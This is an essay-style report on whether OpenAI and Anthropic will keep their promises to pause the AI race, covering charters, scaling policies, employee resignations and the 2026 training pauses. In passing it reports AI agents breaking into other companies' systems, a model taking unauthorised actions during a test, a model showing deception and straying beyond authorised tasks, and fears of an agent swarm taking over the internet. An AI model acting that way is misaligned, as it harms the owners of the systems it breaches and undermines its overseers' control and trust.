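
William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, puts a large lead first among his grounds for ending a race. But Anthropic, in a paper on competition with China up to 2028, treats the lead as something to protect. It wrote that democracies already hold a substantial lead in computing power, and that their main task is to avoid "squandering our advantage". This is an argument for keeping chips from China, which does not require Anthropic to train its models any faster, but it leaves open how large a lead would be enough.

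Amodei's condition, that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe AI can be built safely, goes further than anything Groves offered because it would apply even with a competitor close behind. But Amodei did not name the evidence that would change his mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that careful work will make AI turn out well but hardly argues for it. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. If people who see the same evidence disagree this much, outsiders will find it hard to check a condition that depends on the company's belief.

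### Two promises in writing

OpenAI and Anthropic each once wrote down a condition for stopping. In its 2018 charter, whose text the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) reproduces, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to AGI before it did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

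The clause in OpenAI's charter was generous, since the company would have given up the rewards of winning as well as the race. It was also hard to use, because OpenAI would decide whether a competitor shared humanity's values, and companies seldom think that well of their competitors. Anthropic is now the obvious candidate, since it leads OpenAI on general tests and got a higher safety grade from the Future of Life Institute, yet the two companies compete harder than ever. OpenAI could reply that AGI is not that close or that Anthropic is not safe enough, and the charter names nobody else to settle the question. Saunders gives OpenAI partial credit for the clause but finds it mostly unrealistic.

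In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) updated OpenAI's statement of its aims. According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI now expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This covers more dangers than the charter's clause, and it does not require OpenAI to judge a competitor worthy. But it does not specify what would trigger this cooperation, and it includes no promise to stand aside.

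According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor reports that the company replaced the fixed trigger with a more flexible approach, and that a board member did not want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

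Anthropic attributed its new policy to the race between developers. In the policy, which PC Gamer quotes, the company argued that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also blamed the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost.

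Competitors were already racing when Anthropic made the promise in September 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that spring, and Google was working on Gemini. The competition had since grown fiercer and the regulation Anthropic hoped for had not arrived, but the company must have known that it might one day have to pause while others continued, which is when a commitment to pause matters most.

One defence of the change is that, if the company did not expect to keep the promise, withdrawing it was more honest than leaving it standing. Anthropic (2026) said that the revision would also make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July provides for a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with outside review, and sets out its commitments related to competitors in an appendix. Outsiders can learn more from these reports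 about how dangerous the models are, but they can no longer point to a threshold at which Anthropic has promised to pause.

### A rule for employees

Rotblat had no written rule for when to leave the Manhattan Project. Saunders, who hopes he would have left when Rotblat did, has tried to write one. He says anyone joining a race should write down in advance when and how they would leave it. Reasons to leave should include having a comfortable lead and any change in the builder or the rival that makes the builder's victory less desirable. He doesn't expect an AI company to send everyone home, since it could keep its models at a fixed level of ability and work on making them reliable and selling products.

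Saunders also wants builders to keep checking how close the race is, so that they do not "race [their] own shadow". A competitor close behind may have got that close by copying the leader and may be unable to overtake it. He thinks employees should watch for signs that they cannot uphold their principles, such as managers keeping them in the dark or leaving bad decisions uncorrected. If they see such signs, he thinks the safest default is to leave.

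Saunders followed this rule himself. While OpenAI was drafting its safety framework, a senior executive raised the possibility of releasing a model at the highest level of risk, "Critical". Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release one. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, still had the final word on whether a model was safe enough, and after the board tried and failed to dismiss him, Saunders lost trust in the leadership and resigned. OpenAI then asked him and other departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. It began to withdraw these agreements after they became public. Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project under a similar silence, which lasted forty years.

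Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who trained models at Anthropic, resigned much more publicly on 8 September 2026. Philbrick (2026) reports that Coxon had moved from OpenAI earlier in the year because Anthropic had the better reputation for safety, and then concluded that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credits the resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety. Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared about a week later, but Anthropic had already promised to say more on the subject, so Coxon probably did not prompt it. Public resignations can at least start a debate, which Rotblat's colleagues did not know there was any reason to have.

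### What the companies did in 2026

Groves never slowed the bomb project over its dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, mostly after trouble with their own models.

| Company's step | What prompted it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training | Its agents broke into other companies' systems | Two weeks |
| Anthropic paused training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks |
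| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | The model fell short of its alignment standards | A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | Amodei's plan for pacing | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic will wait before using a new frontier model in AI research | The same plan | 14 days per model |

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The model kept treating its surroundings as a simulation even after it met evidence that it was on the live internet. Both companies then built systems that can halt an agent automatically. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of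 ad hoc decisions.

OpenAI's decision to give up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest any of these companies has come to a stopping condition that worked. According to Reuters, its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up the release because of a standard it had set beforehand. But the company itself judged whether the model met that standard, and it held back only that model while continuing work on the next.

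On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international means of slowing AI development. Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. According to Axios, the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one laboratory from slowing alone. One of them, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

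Amodei's September essay turned this into a three-step plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step alone. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

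In November he also proposed legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, with Amodei proposing to slow down to 50. He now thought 85 was a better figure than 50.

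Häggström supposed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a dangerous level. The voluntary proposal's 14-day waits would then add up to 84 days, far short of the year or two that Amodei said he wanted. The legal proposal's waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is close to what he wanted. These totals are upper limits, because a company could keep improving its models with older ones during each wait.

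### Whether stopping alone achieves anything

When critics call for a company to stop at once, the reply is that this would only change who leads. In November the blogger Scott Alexander named this demand SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and argued against it. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander's Plan A is a global pause, which he supports but thinks unlikely. Plan C covers everything else, where the best hope is that companies worried about safety have a lead and use it well. Plan C is less likely to succeed if those companies' most worried employees resign.

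Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that monitoring and delay cost money, and that a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and close competition would push everyone towards riskier choices. This fits formal models in which competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are evenly matched.

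Every company can argue that it cannot stop because others would continue. OpenAI can say that Anthropic would take the lead, Anthropic can say the same of OpenAI, and both can point to China. Each one's decision to continue is then the other's evidence that stopping would be useless. Rotblat's reason for building a bomb was different, because it depended on a German bomb project that Germany could abandon while the Allies kept working, and did. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a long-standing admirer of Alexander, makes a related objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks Plan C amounts in practice to the same thing as a nationalist call to win, since in both the speaker claims that their side is good and must therefore accelerate. Alexander had once urged people to prefer methods that work better for those who are right, but this one works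 equally well for anybody.

Any company can argue that it should keep going because it is more careful than its competitors, and the argument may be true for one of them. If Anthropic really is more careful, its departure would leave a less careful company in the lead. But a company is a poor judge of its own case, and an argument for continuing in every situation gives it no reason to reconsider. Mowshowitz, who accepts that a global pause probably won't happen, thinks anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. In a reply to Vitalik quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander said that he too wants agreement first. If governments won't agree to a pause, his second choice is a pause among the companies most worried about safety.

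In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a way to find out whether others would follow a company that paused. A leading company would announce that it had stopped capabilities research, define the pause in its own terms, and move its staff to alignment and products. If this did not lead others to pause, it would resume. The plan would test the claim that competitors would simply carry on, though the company would lose some weeks or months of its lead. Irving concedes that companies may find a conditional pause harder to agree to than a plain one, because they would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others had responded.

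The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence that an AI company can stop without falling far behind its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training that summer, and in November they still had the two highest-ranked models, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. But they paused at about the same time, each after incidents of its own, so neither risked losing much ground to the other, and it is unclear whether one followed the other's example.

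### "A gift to China" and "regulatory capture"

Other critics think the companies are already too willing to slow down. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead, because its open-weight models are catching up. The best of them was about three months behind in early December, which is about as long as the longest wait Amodei proposes. But a wait would shorten the leading company's lead by less than the length of the wait, since the company could still sell the new model and use it for other work. Amodei would combine the wait with export controls on chips and talks with Beijing. The objection is much stronger against a long pause by America alone, which he also rejects.

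Some predictions about who would never slow down have already become less certain. In June Scientific American quoted a doubter who said that even leaving China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down". According to Axios, in September Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Endorsing a slowdown is easy, and Musk has not yet had to carry one out, but his endorsement gives the other companies some evidence besides his past behaviour.

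David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning the companies want rules that would shut out competitors. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

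A rule can be unfair even when the danger is real. The waiting period answers Sacks better than the survey does, because it would apply to a company with a much stronger model before it applied to the companies behind it. Anthropic, whose model ranks first, would be among the first to wait. Requirements for testing, audits and resident evaluators are more open to his charge, since a company with billions in revenue can pay for them far more easily than a new one can.
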